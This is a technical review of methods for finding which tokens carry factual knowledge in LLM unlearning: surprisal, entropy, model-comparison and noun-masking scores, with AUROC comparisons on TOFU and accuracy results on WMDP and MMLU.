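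These results count against the claim that high-surprisal tokens are mostly knowledge tokens, but they don't refute it directly. A method can fail because it keeps too many useless words or because it deletes too many useful ones, and a question-answering score doesn't show which happened. The classifier also differs from the other methods in several ways, including its training data and its access to later text. Broken grammar is a less likely explanation for the poor scores, since the classifier's output is fragmentary too.

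Later comparisons broadly agree that the classifier works well, but they don't establish why. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six methods and found that LLMLingua, its long-document version LongLLMLingua, and LLMLingua-2 had an advantage when they deleted a larger share of the text. The first two use surprisal, so how a method applies it evidently matters too. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which LLMLingua-2 performed strongly overall.

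*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested compression methods by shortening documents to about a quarter of their length, then asking questions the methods had not seen. The classifier, LLMLingua-2, kept 21% to 23% of the words in the sentences that contained the evidence, while random deletion kept 24% to 25%. Yet LLMLingua-2 scored highest on those questions when all methods had the same number of tokens. A plausible explanation is that it chose more useful words within each sentence, which a token-level unlearning method also has to do.

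Surprisal works much better for compression when the method is given the question in advance. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes LongLLMLingua as combining "contrastive perplexity" with a reordering of the documents. Contrastive perplexity compares a token's surprisal with and without the question. In Pan and colleagues' results, LongLLMLingua scored 39.0 on single documents, close to the 39.7 for the full text and far above the 16.2 for Selective Context. Reordering the documents also helps, so the surprisal difference doesn't account for the whole improvement. But the question lets the method separate words that matter for a particular subject from words that are unexpected in general, which plain surprisal can't do.

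## Why facts a model knows can have low surprisal

A locator based on surprisal could miss most of the facts a developer wants to remove, even if every surprising word in a text stated a fact. Unlearning targets what a model already knows, and for a language model, knowing a fact largely means giving high probability, and therefore low surprisal, to the words that state it.

### What learning does to the numbers

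Koh and colleagues measured the effect on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using the answers about 20 of the 200 invented authors. A model trained on all 200 gave the knowledge tokens in those answers an average probability of 0.957, while one trained without the 20 gave them 0.415. Converted directly, these are surprisals of about 0.06 and 1.27 bits. With 3 billion parameters, the probabilities were 0.985 and 0.422, or about 0.02 and 1.24 bits. The larger model recalled the facts it was trained on better, but it was hardly better at guessing facts it had never seen.

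These figures are surprisals of mean probabilities. The mean surprisal is always at least as high and can be much higher. If a model gave half the tokens a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.03, the mean probability would be 0.415, which has a surprisal of 1.3 bits, but the mean surprisal would be 2.7 bits.

Even so, the mean probability limits how many of the known tokens can be surprising. No probability exceeds 1, so the share of tokens with a probability of $q$ or less can be at most

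$$\frac{1-\bar p}{1-q},$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean. With a mean of 0.957, at most 8.6% of the knowledge tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less. A locator that flagged every token with at least 1 bit of surprisal would therefore have a recall of at most 8.6% on the smaller model and 3% on the larger one. On the smaller model that never saw the 20 authors, similar reasoning gives a recall of at least 17%, and it could be far higher.

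TOFU probably exaggerates the problem, because the model trains repeatedly on the exact sentences that the experimenter later scores. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, looked at facts that a model had picked up in ordinary training. They took 50 real question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark about well-known people, and had GPT-5.5 invent 50 more in the same format. Then they examined the model's predictions at the positions of the knowledge tokens:

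| Average at knowledge-token positions | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.0 bits | 5.7 bits |
| Probability of the top candidate | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Combined probability of the top five | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Entropy was again much lower for familiar facts, but it was far higher than the TOFU models' entropy on their own familiar facts. It also varied widely among the real facts, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 bits. These figures suggest that a locator would miss fewer facts of this kind than the TOFU results imply, but they don't measure the surprisal of the correct answer, since the top candidate may be wrong.

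A TOFU question also specifies which fact comes next, which ordinary prose often doesn't do. After "Carmen Montenegro", a biography could give her genre, her birthplace or her parents. A model that has learned all three would split its probability among them until the text reached a word such as "genre", and would then assign high probability to "Historical Fiction". The word "genre" would have the higher surprisal, and an annotator would probably label it structural. If the sentence began "Historical fiction is the genre in which", the fact itself would have high surprisal, even for a model that had learned it well.

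Low surprisal makes a fact harder to remove as well as harder to find. Gradient ascent pushes down the raw score of the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. When $p$ is 0.957, $1-p$ is 0.043, about a fourteenth of its value when $p$ is 0.415. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) give the example "Harry Potter's two best friends are", after which their model gave almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Gradient ascent would need a very large number of steps before "Ron" was no longer the most likely token, and "Hermione" would then replace it.

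### Why entropy can still rank the tokens

A locator doesn't need a fixed threshold. Koh and colleagues weight each token by its share of the entropy in its own answer. Suppose a ten-token answer has two knowledge tokens with an entropy of 0.1 bits each and eight other tokens with 0.01 bits each. With weights scaled to average 1, each knowledge token gets about 3.6 and each of the others about 0.36. If every entropy were ten times higher, the weights would be the same. A locator can therefore use entropy to find facts that the model knows very well, as long as the model is even more certain of the structural tokens.

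Koh and colleagues found that structural tokens on TOFU were concentrated at the lowest entropies and knowledge tokens were more often at higher ones, although the model also predicted some knowledge tokens with high confidence. The pattern looked similar after 3, 7 and 10 passes of unlearning, and in the model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The ranking therefore seems to hold despite large changes in how well the model knows the facts.

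But a single ordinary word can change these proportions. If one of the eight structural tokens in the example had an entropy of 0.5 bits, because the writer could have phrased that part differently, its weight would be about 6.5 and the weight of each knowledge token would fall to 1.3. Such cases are less likely in TOFU, because the model memorises the wording along with the fact. A model that learned a hazardous fact from many documents has probably seen it in many wordings, so its entropy could be low on the fact and high on the phrasing. Entropy would then rank the phrasing tokens above the knowledge tokens. WMDP's documents have no token labels, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens.

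Xu and colleagues use entropy in the opposite way to Koh and colleagues. They treat high entropy as a sign that the model has forgotten a fact. They find the knowledge tokens with software that recognises names, and train the model to become more uncertain at those tokens. The two uses are compatible because Koh and colleagues compare positions within one answer, while Xu and colleagues compare known facts with unknown ones. However, a fixed entropy threshold across a whole forget set would tend to flag facts the model never knew and miss those it knows best.

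Favoring low-surprisal tokens instead doesn't single out the facts a model knows. Weighted gradient ascent, one of the methods Koh and colleagues tested, weights each token by a power of the model's confidence in it, so known facts get large weights. Structural tokens usually get even larger ones, because the model is usually more certain of them.

### Scoring text that a model has not learned yet

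Token filtering happens before the model has learned the targeted facts, so a developer could score the text with a model that hasn't learned them either. Knowledge tokens would then have higher surprisal, as they did in the model that wasn't trained on the 20 TOFU authors. Even in that model, many knowledge tokens must have been fairly easy to guess, since their average probability was 0.415. The question narrows the options, and a model can usually complete a word such as "Optometrist" from its first piece.

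A scoring model that lacks the facts will also assign high surprisal to other tokens. In the *Rho-1* study by Lin and colleagues, 26% of the tracked tokens had a high loss that fell during training and 11% had a high loss throughout. Taking these groups at face value, 37% of the tokens were surprising at the start, and about three in ten of those stayed surprising. Surprisal at the start can't distinguish the tokens that stayed surprising from the rest.

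By the end of training, 23% of tokens had a high loss (the 11% whose loss had stayed high and another 12% whose loss had risen), and these included none of the tokens the model had just learned. High surprisal can therefore identify new material before training, but not after the model has learned it. These groups are a simplification, because the loss on many tokens kept fluctuating. *ssToken* (2025), a later paper on choosing training tokens, describes tokens whose loss stayed low as already mastered, and those whose loss stayed high or rose as difficult or noisy.

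### Comparing two predictions

To find the tokens that the model learned, a developer can compare its surprisal with that of a model that lacks the knowledge. For a token $x_t$, the surprisal difference is

$$d_t = s_t^{\text{without}} - s_t^{\text{with}} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{with}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{without}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

For the average TOFU probabilities above, it comes to about 1.2 bits. The next table applies it to the sentence "The lighthouse is large and was built in 1874", with made-up probabilities and an added typing error:

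| Word | Surprisal with knowledge of the lighthouse | Surprisal without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1874" | 0.15 bits | 6.6 bits | 6.5 bits |
| "was" | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits | 0 |
| "large" | 2.3 bits | 2.3 bits | 0 |
| "lighthuose" | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits | 0 |

In the model that has learned the lighthouse's date, "1874" is as predictable as "was". In the other model, "1874" has high surprisal, but less than the typing error. Only the difference between the two models' surprisals singles out the date, because uncertainty about wording and noise is the same in both and cancels. Real models never match this closely, so the difference also reflects whatever else differs between them.

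Researchers used this idea long before anyone applied it to unlearning. In *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, Moore and Lewis (2010) picked sentences from a large general collection to train models for tasks such as machine translation. They scored each sentence by comparing its average surprisal under a model of the specialised domain with its average surprisal under a model of the general collection. This produced better models from less data than either random selection or a score based on the domain model alone. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) calls the method standard and tries to improve on it.

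The comparison picks out a subject's style as well as its content. If one model were trained on cookery books and the other on general text, their surprisal would differ greatly on "simmer" and "whisk" as well as on the temperatures. That is fine for collecting cookery text, but an unlearning method that used the comparison would target the whole vocabulary of cookery. Moore and Lewis also gave each sentence a single score, which doesn't show which of its words matter.

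*Rho-1* applied the comparison to single tokens, using a reference model trained on about 500 million tokens of good mathematical text. A large difference marks a token that the reference model can predict and the model in training can't yet, so the token is probably learnable and relevant. Lin and colleagues found that most tokens selected this way were closely related to mathematics. On a test of school-level word problems, a model with about 1 billion parameters scored 6.4% after ordinary training on the web pages and 29.8% after training on the selected tokens.

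They also tried scoring tokens with a reference model's loss or entropy alone, to filter out noise. The same test score then rose from 6.3% to 7.1% at best. This suggests that the comparison adds a great deal beyond uncertainty alone, but the reference model's training data also differed. In the main experiment it had learned from carefully chosen and synthetic text, while here it had seen only the same web pages as the model being trained. Both experiments also aimed to choose useful training material, and a token can be useful for learning mathematics without stating a mathematical fact.

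### Where to find a model without the knowledge

For unlearning, the natural comparison is with a model that never saw the forget set. Such a model usually doesn't exist, and training one from scratch would make unlearning unnecessary. Eldan and Russinovich avoided this by going the other way. They trained Llama2-7B further on the Harry Potter books and looked at which candidates at each position gained from the extra training. From the raw scores of the two models, $v_{\text{base}}$ and $v_{\text{more}}$, they estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict:

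$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{more}} - v_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. After "His best friends were", the further-trained model names Ron and Hermione even though nothing in the prompt refers to the books, so this comparison lowers the scores of both names.

Extra training has the least effect on the facts the model already knows best. Surprisal can't fall below zero, so the surprisal of a token with 0.06 bits can fall by at most 0.06 bits. The raw scores have no such limit, but Eldan and Russinovich noticed the same difficulty with them. When the text already named a main character, completions from the books were so probable that further training seemed to make almost no difference. The comparison can also fail when there are two right answers. If the original model slightly prefers "Ron" and the further-trained one prefers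 "Hermione", the formula can make "Ron" even more likely.

They therefore also compared the original text with a version without its distinctive names. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 terms and suggested generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They used the model's predictions on the altered text as the generic predictions. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", replacing only the predicted word would teach the model that Harry is called Jon, so they left repeated terms out of the training loss. They expected the technique to be more limited with non-fiction and textbooks, which are closer to hazardous material than novels are.

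Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train two small assistant models instead. One learns from the full benchmark data and the other only from the retain set. The method selects a token for unlearning if the probabilities that the assistants give it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

$$|p_{\text{full}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - p_{\text{retain}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})| > \gamma.$$

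This is a difference in probability, which can rank tokens differently from a difference in surprisal. When a token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the increase is 0.9 and its surprisal falls by about 4.2 bits. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the increase is only about 0.01, but its surprisal falls by about 6.6 bits. The rule therefore favours facts that the full assistant knows well, which plain surprisal misses, and passes over facts that the assistant knows only faintly.

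Wan and colleagues also intended the unlearning loss to cover the two tokens on either side of each selected one, because early experiments showed that this helped to remove whole phrases. When a name spans several tokens, even a model that doesn't know the fact can often complete the name after its first piece, so the difference may be large only at that piece. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared a model before and after unlearning, on 300 questions and answers about Stephen King. Although their unlearning method rewards or penalises whole responses, the model's predictions shifted about three times as much at knowledge tokens as elsewhere, and mainly at the first token of each knowledge span. A window lowers precision, however. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, selecting "Historical" would bring in "Fiction", but also "genre", "of" and the full stop.

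Wan and colleagues tried both neural assistants and n-gram models, which only count short word sequences, and judged the n-gram models better overall. On TOFU, the n-gram models used three-token sequences and about 20 megabytes of memory. A model this simple can't capture much information about an author. It probably detects phrases that appear only in the forget set, whether they state facts or are just worded unusually.

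TOFU also makes it easy to train an assistant without the facts, because they are invented and the retain set contains none of them. To do the same for hazardous knowledge, someone would first have to remove the subject from a much larger body of text, which is the problem token filtering is meant to solve. If related facts stayed in the second assistant's training data, both assistants would predict the targeted tokens well and the difference between their predictions would disappear.

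TNPO, another method Koh and colleagues tested, is an extreme case. It weights each token by comparing the model during unlearning with the same model before unlearning. The two are identical at the start, so every token gets a weight of exactly 1. The comparison measures how much the model has already forgotten, and at first it doesn't show which tokens carry the knowledge.

### One model in two contexts

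Wu and Zhou need no second model. They hide all the nouns in a question and measure how much the model's prediction of each answer token changes:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<i})\right|,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the question with its nouns masked. If a model answers "In Lisbon" with a probability of 0.95 for "Lisbon" when the question names the author, and 0.05 when it doesn't, the score is large even though the model knows the fact well. Wu and Zhou rely on this signal for deeply memorised facts. They give it a weight of 0.7 and entropy a weight of 0.3, because entropy may catch facts that the model has learned only weakly.

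The score measures how much a token depends on the question, which isn't quite the same as whether it carries the knowledge. Suppose the answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." With the nouns in the question hidden, the model is unlikely to predict "Carmen", so that token could get a very high score even though it only repeats the question. The text before "Historical", however, already contains the author's name and the word "genre". The model may therefore predict "Historical" almost as well as it would with the nouns visible, which would give the most important word a low score.

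This problem should be smaller for short answers that don't repeat the question, and in Wu and Zhou's experiments on WMDP, where there is no separate question and they mask noun phrases in the passage itself. They acknowledge that hiding nouns is a rule of thumb and may work less well when a text refers to things by pronouns. The absolute value adds another source of error, because a token scores equally highly whether hiding the nouns makes it more or less likely.

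All these comparisons identify tokens whose surprisal depends on some extra training or context, but they don't show whether the model should keep that knowledge. A harmless technical term that appears only in the forget set can have as large a surprisal difference as a dangerous detail. *Learning What to Forget* proposes judging a token by whether forgetting it conflicts with what the model should retain. Its method learns token weights during unlearning instead of taking them from annotations, other models or probability-based rules. This could protect the harmless term, but only if the retain set contains text that depends on it.

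## How well uncertainty scores match labelled knowledge tokens

Two 2026 papers directly tested how well uncertainty scores locate knowledge tokens, using TOFU answers in which those tokens were labelled. In both, tokens with high surprisal or entropy were more likely than others to be knowledge tokens, but the scores often ranked other tokens above knowledge tokens. In one test, a rule that picked nouns did as well as entropy.

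### Two sets of labels

In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled TOFU's tokens by hand as important or unimportant. Four members of the team reviewed each question and answer, and they kept a label if at least half of them agreed. This works well for clear facts, such as the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents, where they marked "mother", "Waiter/Waitress", "father" and "Optometrist" in the answer.

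Many TOFU questions are vaguer than that. One asks how an author would advise people who want to write about leadership. Yang and colleagues marked 11 of the 30 words in the answer, including every word of "draw lessons from their own experiences" except "their". Another team could reasonably have marked different words, because the answer contains no specific fact.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, had ChatGPT-4o pick out the words that answer each question. Their instructions were narrower. A writer's name counted only if the question asked for it, and words such as "mother" and "father" didn't count if the question asked about the parents' occupations. To check consistency, they ran the same instructions three times on the 40 questions about two of the writers in the dataset. Between any two runs, 87% to 91% of the words chosen in either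 were chosen in both. This shows that ChatGPT applied the instructions consistently, but not that the instructions pick the right words.

Under these instructions, the same words can be labelled differently depending on the question. "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" is knowledge if the question asks for the name of an author born in Taipei, but structural in an answer about her books. A research paper or a manual has no question attached, so to label one this way, someone would first have to decide what a reader should be unable to learn from it.

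Yang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each answer by probability and found that the tokens they had labelled important were more common among the less probable ones. They therefore proposed one minus confidence as a token weight that needs no labels. But they collected the rankings throughout unlearning, while their method was lowering the probability of important tokens with a weight of 0.7 and of other tokens with a weight of 0.3. Some of the pattern may therefore be a result of the unlearning.

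### Entropy against the hand-made labels

Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring tokens with the model as it was before unlearning. Their own weight for token $i$ in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$\omega_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j},$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy at that position.

One example is the answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." The question already includes the author's name and nationality, so only the last two words are new. Entropy was the only score that singled them out. Rules that select nouns or named entities also highlighted words such as "author" and "Aysha Al-Hashim", which repeat the question. Confidence-based weights often emphasised words with little meaning.

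For the full test, Koh and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' labels and the 400 answers about 20 of the authors. Entropy beat every other score by at least 0.06 in AUROC. One minus confidence was the best confidence-based score at 0.66, which puts entropy at about 0.72. Two other confidence-based weights did no better than chance. TNPO could not beat chance because it gives every token the same weight before unlearning starts. Weighted gradient ascent, which favours tokens the model is confident about, did worse than chance.

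The AUROC of 0.66 is the most direct published evidence on whether knowledge sits at high-surprisal tokens. It applies to surprisal as well as to one minus confidence, because both rank tokens in the same order. For a randomly chosen knowledge token and structural token from these answers, the knowledge token has the higher surprisal about two-thirds of the time.

Preparing the labels introduced some errors. Yang and colleagues had stored the important words of each question and answer as one string without spaces, so Koh and colleagues wrote a program to match them back to the text. A typing error split "Immutable" into "Immut" and "ble", and the program sometimes mistook the first letter of a word such as "appreciate" for the article "a". Koh and colleagues corrected such cases by hand. In another answer, the stored words were out of order, and the program recovered only fragments of "father"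 and "mother". Errors like these tend to move every score towards 0.5, but they are unlikely to explain much of the gap between 0.72 and 1.

Labelling every piece of a word may also make entropy look worse than it is. In the answer about the parents, entropy picked out "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of "Waiter" and "Optometrist". The later pieces are also labelled as knowledge tokens, but they are easy to predict after the first. Their low entropy lowers the AUROC, although a model that can no longer produce "Opt" in this context may not need to unlearn the rest of the word.

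Koh and colleagues also tried labels that required no human judgement. They had a model trained on all of TOFU condense each answer into a short phrase, and labelled the words in that phrase as knowledge. With these labels, the AUROC of entropy fell to 0.58 and that of one minus confidence to 0.54. They preferred the hand-made labels because the phrases sometimes left out important parts of the answer. For the question about advice, the model returned only "Acknowledge and appreciate individually", omitting the part about drawing lessons from experience.

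Although they describe entropy as the best score in this version too, the noun rule arguably did better. It caught 58.4% of the knowledge tokens and wrongly flagged 33.7% of the others. A rule that only says yes or no has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + \text{share caught} - \text{share wrongly flagged}}{2},$$

which comes to 0.62 here. Short phrases probably consist mostly of nouns, so these labels may favour the noun rule. With the hand-made labels, entropy had fewer false alarms than the noun rule at the same recall.

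### A second test with different labels

*Learning What to Forget* repeated the comparison using Zhou and colleagues' labels and a wider range of scores. Entropy, one minus confidence and the noun rule all scored 0.67 to 0.68. Three methods that the paper groups as using auxiliary models scored between 0.54 and 0.63. A score learned from the model's internal activations during unlearning reached 0.75, the highest.

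In the table, 0.34 and 0.62 are calculated from other published numbers, and 0.72 is inferred from the reported lead.

| Score | Koh and colleagues, hand-made labels | Koh and colleagues, automatic labels | *Learning What to Forget*, ChatGPT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | about 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67–0.68 |
| One minus confidence (same order as surprisal) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Noun rule | below entropy | 0.62 | 0.67–0.68 |
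| Weight that rises with confidence | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Auxiliary models | not tested | not tested | 0.54–0.63 |
| Learned from activations | not tested | not tested | 0.75 |

The 0.33 in the last column is the AUROC for a saturation weight, which is larger for tokens the model still predicts confidently. This weight ranks tokens in the opposite order to one minus confidence, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1. The 0.33 is therefore the same finding as the 0.67 for surprisal. It also shows that a method that concentrates on confident predictions will usually put its largest weights on structural tokens.

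*Learning What to Forget* calculated an AUROC for each answer and then averaged them. The saturation weight's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.17 across answers, so by the same relation, surprisal's must be 0.17 as well. Surprisal's average was 0.67, and one standard deviation below that is 0.50, which is chance level. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, surprisal did no better than chance on about one answer in six. The learned score varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

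The low scores of the auxiliary-model methods are unexpected, since comparing two models should cancel out uncertainty about wording. The problem may be how the methods use the comparison. Two of them, from a paper by Wan and colleagues, turn the difference between the models into a yes-or-no decision, which discards the ranking among the selected tokens. In the paper's examples, they also mark large parts of the answer. A graded surprisal difference might do better, but neither test included one.

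The noun rule is just as crude, yet it matched entropy without using the language model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no rule, an AUROC of 0.67 means that the share of knowledge tokens it flags is 34 percentage points higher than the share of other tokens it flags. Entropy may therefore work on TOFU in large part because names and nouns are harder to predict than function words.

### Why entropy led in one test and tied in the other

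One minus confidence scored almost the same in both tests, while entropy fell from about 0.72 to between 0.67 and 0.68. Nobody has compared the tests while changing only one thing, but three differences between them could explain the drop.

The labels may explain this. After "her" in the sentence about the parents, a model might split its probability between "mother" and "father", which would make entropy high at that position. This counts as a success under the hand-made labels, which mark "mother", but as a false alarm under the ChatGPT instructions.

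Temperature could also matter. Koh and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1.5 when they unlearned these 20 authors. The unlearning experiments in *Learning What to Forget* settled on 0.16 for the same method, which makes the model's predictions far more sharply peaked. If the AUROC tests used similar settings, the two papers measured rather different quantities. Lowering the temperature can even reverse the order of two positions:

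| Probabilities at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one token, 0.001 for each of 100 others | 1.13 bits | 0.003 bits |
| 0.8 for one token, 0.2 for one other | 0.72 bits | 0.32 bits |

At the lower temperature, the many unlikely candidates in the top row have probabilities close to zero, while the single rival in the bottom row still has a meaningful probability. Surprisal is computed at a fixed temperature of 1, so it can't be tuned this way.

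The last difference is how the papers combined answers. Koh and colleagues drew one curve per method for the whole set, which suggests that they compared tokens across answers as well as within them. Suppose one answer has a knowledge token with an entropy of 3 bits and a structural token with 1 bit, and another has a knowledge token with 0.5 bits and a structural token with 0.2. Within each answer, the knowledge token has the higher entropy. When the two answers are pooled, the second answer's knowledge token has lower entropy than the first answer's structural token, so only three of the four knowledge-structural pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

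The entropy weight fixes this by rescaling each answer's scores. The weights become 1.5 and 0.5 in one answer and about 1.43 and 0.57 in the other, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1. One minus confidence is not rescaled, so entropy's lead in the earlier test may come partly from the rescaling rather than from entropy being a better sign of knowledge. The later test used a separate AUROC for each answer, which rescaling does not change, and the two scores tied.

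### What an AUROC of 0.67 means for a document

On TOFU, a fairly large share of each answer is knowledge. Knowledge tokens may be much rarer in a longer document, and a locator with a modest AUROC would then raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a text has 100 tokens that carry the targeted knowledge and 900 structural tokens, and the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. The next table shows how many of the structural tokens a locator would wrongly flag at three thresholds, for an AUROC of 0.67 (surprisal) and 0.75 (the learned score).

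| Knowledge tokens caught | False alarms at 0.67 | Precision | False alarms at 0.75 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 110 | 21% | 63 | 32% |
| 60 | 315 | 16% | 218 | 22% |
| 90 | 666 | 12% | 566 | 14% |

With an AUROC of 0.67, the locator has to flag 375 tokens to catch 60 of the 100 knowledge tokens. So 16% of the flagged tokens are knowledge tokens, and the rest are ordinary language. Picking tokens at random would give 10%. The noun rule's measured rates with the automatic labels, 58.4% and 33.7%, would also give 16% in such a text.

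These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true share of knowledge tokens in a hazardous document or the shape of the score distributions. Precision depends heavily on that share. If 200 of the 1,000 tokens carried knowledge, the same rates of success and error would give a precision of 30%. A locator can look considerably more precise on TOFU's dense answers than on a long report, even if its AUROC is the same on both.

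Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a strict threshold improves precision but misses most of the knowledge tokens, and a loose one flags most of the text. To catch 90 knowledge tokens with 90 false alarms, a locator would need an AUROC of about 0.965 under the same assumptions.

Soft weights remove the need for a threshold, but most of the weight can still fall on structural tokens because there are so many more of them. If the average knowledge token in this text had three times the weight of the average structural token, the 100 knowledge tokens would receive 300 units of weight and the 900 structural tokens would receive 900. Structural tokens would therefore receive three quarters of the total weight, compared with nine tenths if all tokens were weighted equally.

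### How far the results apply beyond TOFU

Both tests used TOFU answers about the same 20 invented authors. This setup probably helps an uncertainty score match the labels, because the question gives the topic, most of the answer's wording repeats the question or follows a pattern common to many answers, and the models had memorised the exact sentences.

Memorisation might also make the scores match the labels less well, because it leaves many tokens of both kinds with almost no surprisal, so small differences determine their ranking. A model that has learned less about a subject could show a clearer contrast between facts and function words. Neither test shows which effect would be larger on ordinary documents.

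The two tests also cover a narrow range of knowledge. In a typical TOFU answer, a reader could underline the knowledge in one or a few short spans. Neither test included a procedure whose order matters, or a set of statements that are dangerous only in combination. *Learning What to Forget* acknowledges that the division between knowledge tokens and structural ones may be only approximate in natural language. Zhou and colleagues think the knowledge in WMDP often lies in a text's overall pattern of word use and can't be pinned to particular tokens, and that their approach may therefore not work there. If they are right, the knowledge tokens in hazardous text are hard to label, whichever score is used.

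Long texts are also harder to label. In MUSE, a benchmark that includes the Harry Potter books, each sample has about 175,000 words, more than ChatGPT-4o could process at once. Zhou and colleagues therefore used DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. They hid one word at a time and marked it for unlearning if DistilBERT failed to predict it. These labels are themselves based on predictability, so comparing surprisal with them would mainly test whether the same words are hard for both models to predict. It couldn't show whether those words carry the knowledge.

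A test on real documents would also have to compare tokens that are far apart. Ranking the words of one short answer is easier than deciding whether a word in the opening sentence matters more than a number ten pages later, especially since models tend to predict the beginning of a text less accurately. *Learning What to Forget* includes unlearning experiments on paragraphs about real public figures, but its AUROC comparison covers only TOFU.

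There is even less evidence on hazardous text. Neither AUROC comparison included any biology, chemistry or computer security. Rathi and Radford marked medical phrases, which are closer to technical writing, but their filter used a trained classifier instead of an uncertainty score. WMDP's documents can't be used for this comparison because they have no token labels.

Moderation labels that mark individual tokens in a model's output as harmful would need care if used as a substitute for knowledge labels. They could include an insult or threat that conveys no knowledge and miss a critical temperature that looks harmless by itself. Useful labels would have to come from people who understand the subject well enough to identify the essential details.

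## Whether better token selection removes more knowledge

On TOFU, entropy and surprisal rank a knowledge token above a structural one about two times in three. Unlearning might work well despite the ranking's mistakes, or even a perfect ranking might improve it little. To find out, researchers have to run unlearning with different token weights and compare the resulting models.

### Small gains on WMDP

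Any method can lower a WMDP score by damaging the model more. Koh and colleagues therefore compared versions of the 3-billion-parameter StableLM Zephyr after unlearning had lowered each one's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 45% to about 35%. The table shows accuracy in percent, and lower is better in the first two columns.

| Tokens that got the most weight | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
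|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.02 | 35.78 | 45.04 |
| None (plain gradient ascent) | 39.83 | 29.79 | 35.13 |
| Nouns | 38.57 | 31.25 | 34.30 |
| Named entities | 36.45 | 28.64 | 35.06 |
| High-entropy tokens | 36.45 | 29.79 | 35.22 |

Entropy weighting beat plain gradient ascent by 3.4 points on biology and tied with it on cybersecurity. But a rule that acted only on named entities matched entropy weighting on biology and beat it by about a point on cybersecurity.

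Guessing gives 25% on all three tests, so the margin above 25% better measures how much knowledge is left. Plain gradient ascent removed 47% of that margin in biology and 49% on MMLU, so it was hardly selective. Entropy weighting removed 59% in biology with the same general damage. Li and colleagues' CUT, which selects no tokens, brought the larger Zephyr-7B's biology score close to 25% with little loss on MMLU. The models differ, but the gap suggests that the type of unlearning update matters more than the token weights.

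Wu and Zhou added token selection to four existing methods. They ranked tokens by their score of 70% masking and 30% entropy, and in the version shown here only the top 20% in each text receive the update. Two of the methods are plain and weighted gradient ascent. The third, NPO, lowers the probability of the forget text relative to the original model, which makes training more stable. The fourth, RMU, comes from Li and colleagues and pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with token selection:

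| Method | Llama-2-7B: biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Qwen-3-8B: biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.2 → 42.1 | 27.4 → 23.2 | 51.6 → 52.3 | 49.3 → 47.2 | 33.6 → 31.6 | 56.2 → 58.6 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 38.4 → 36.5 | 26.1 → 24.6 | 53.2 → 53.8 | 43.1 → 41.5 | 28.7 → 26.0 | 58.2 → 60.4 |
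| NPO | 34.7 → 32.8 | 25.5 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 56.9 | 42.6 → 40.8 | 28.0 → 25.4 | 57.1 → 61.6 |
| RMU | 36.3 → 35.6 | 29.9 → 25.4 | 50.3 → 54.1 | 42.4 → 42.0 | 30.2 → 26.2 | 57.5 → 62.3 |

Selection did better in all 24 comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. The average improvement is 1.3 points on biology, 2.8 on cybersecurity and 2.6 on MMLU. Part of the cybersecurity gain means little, because a score of 23.2% doesn't show more forgetting than the 25% expected from guessing. The soft version, which gives every token a graded weight, did worse than no selection in 5 of the 24 comparisons.

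Even the gains from hard selection may not come entirely from choosing the right tokens. Dropping 80% of the tokens also changes the strength of the update, as Wu and Zhou acknowledge. A run on a random 20% of the tokens would separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include this control. Most of the score also comes from masking, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of entropy on its own.

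### Opposite uses of entropy

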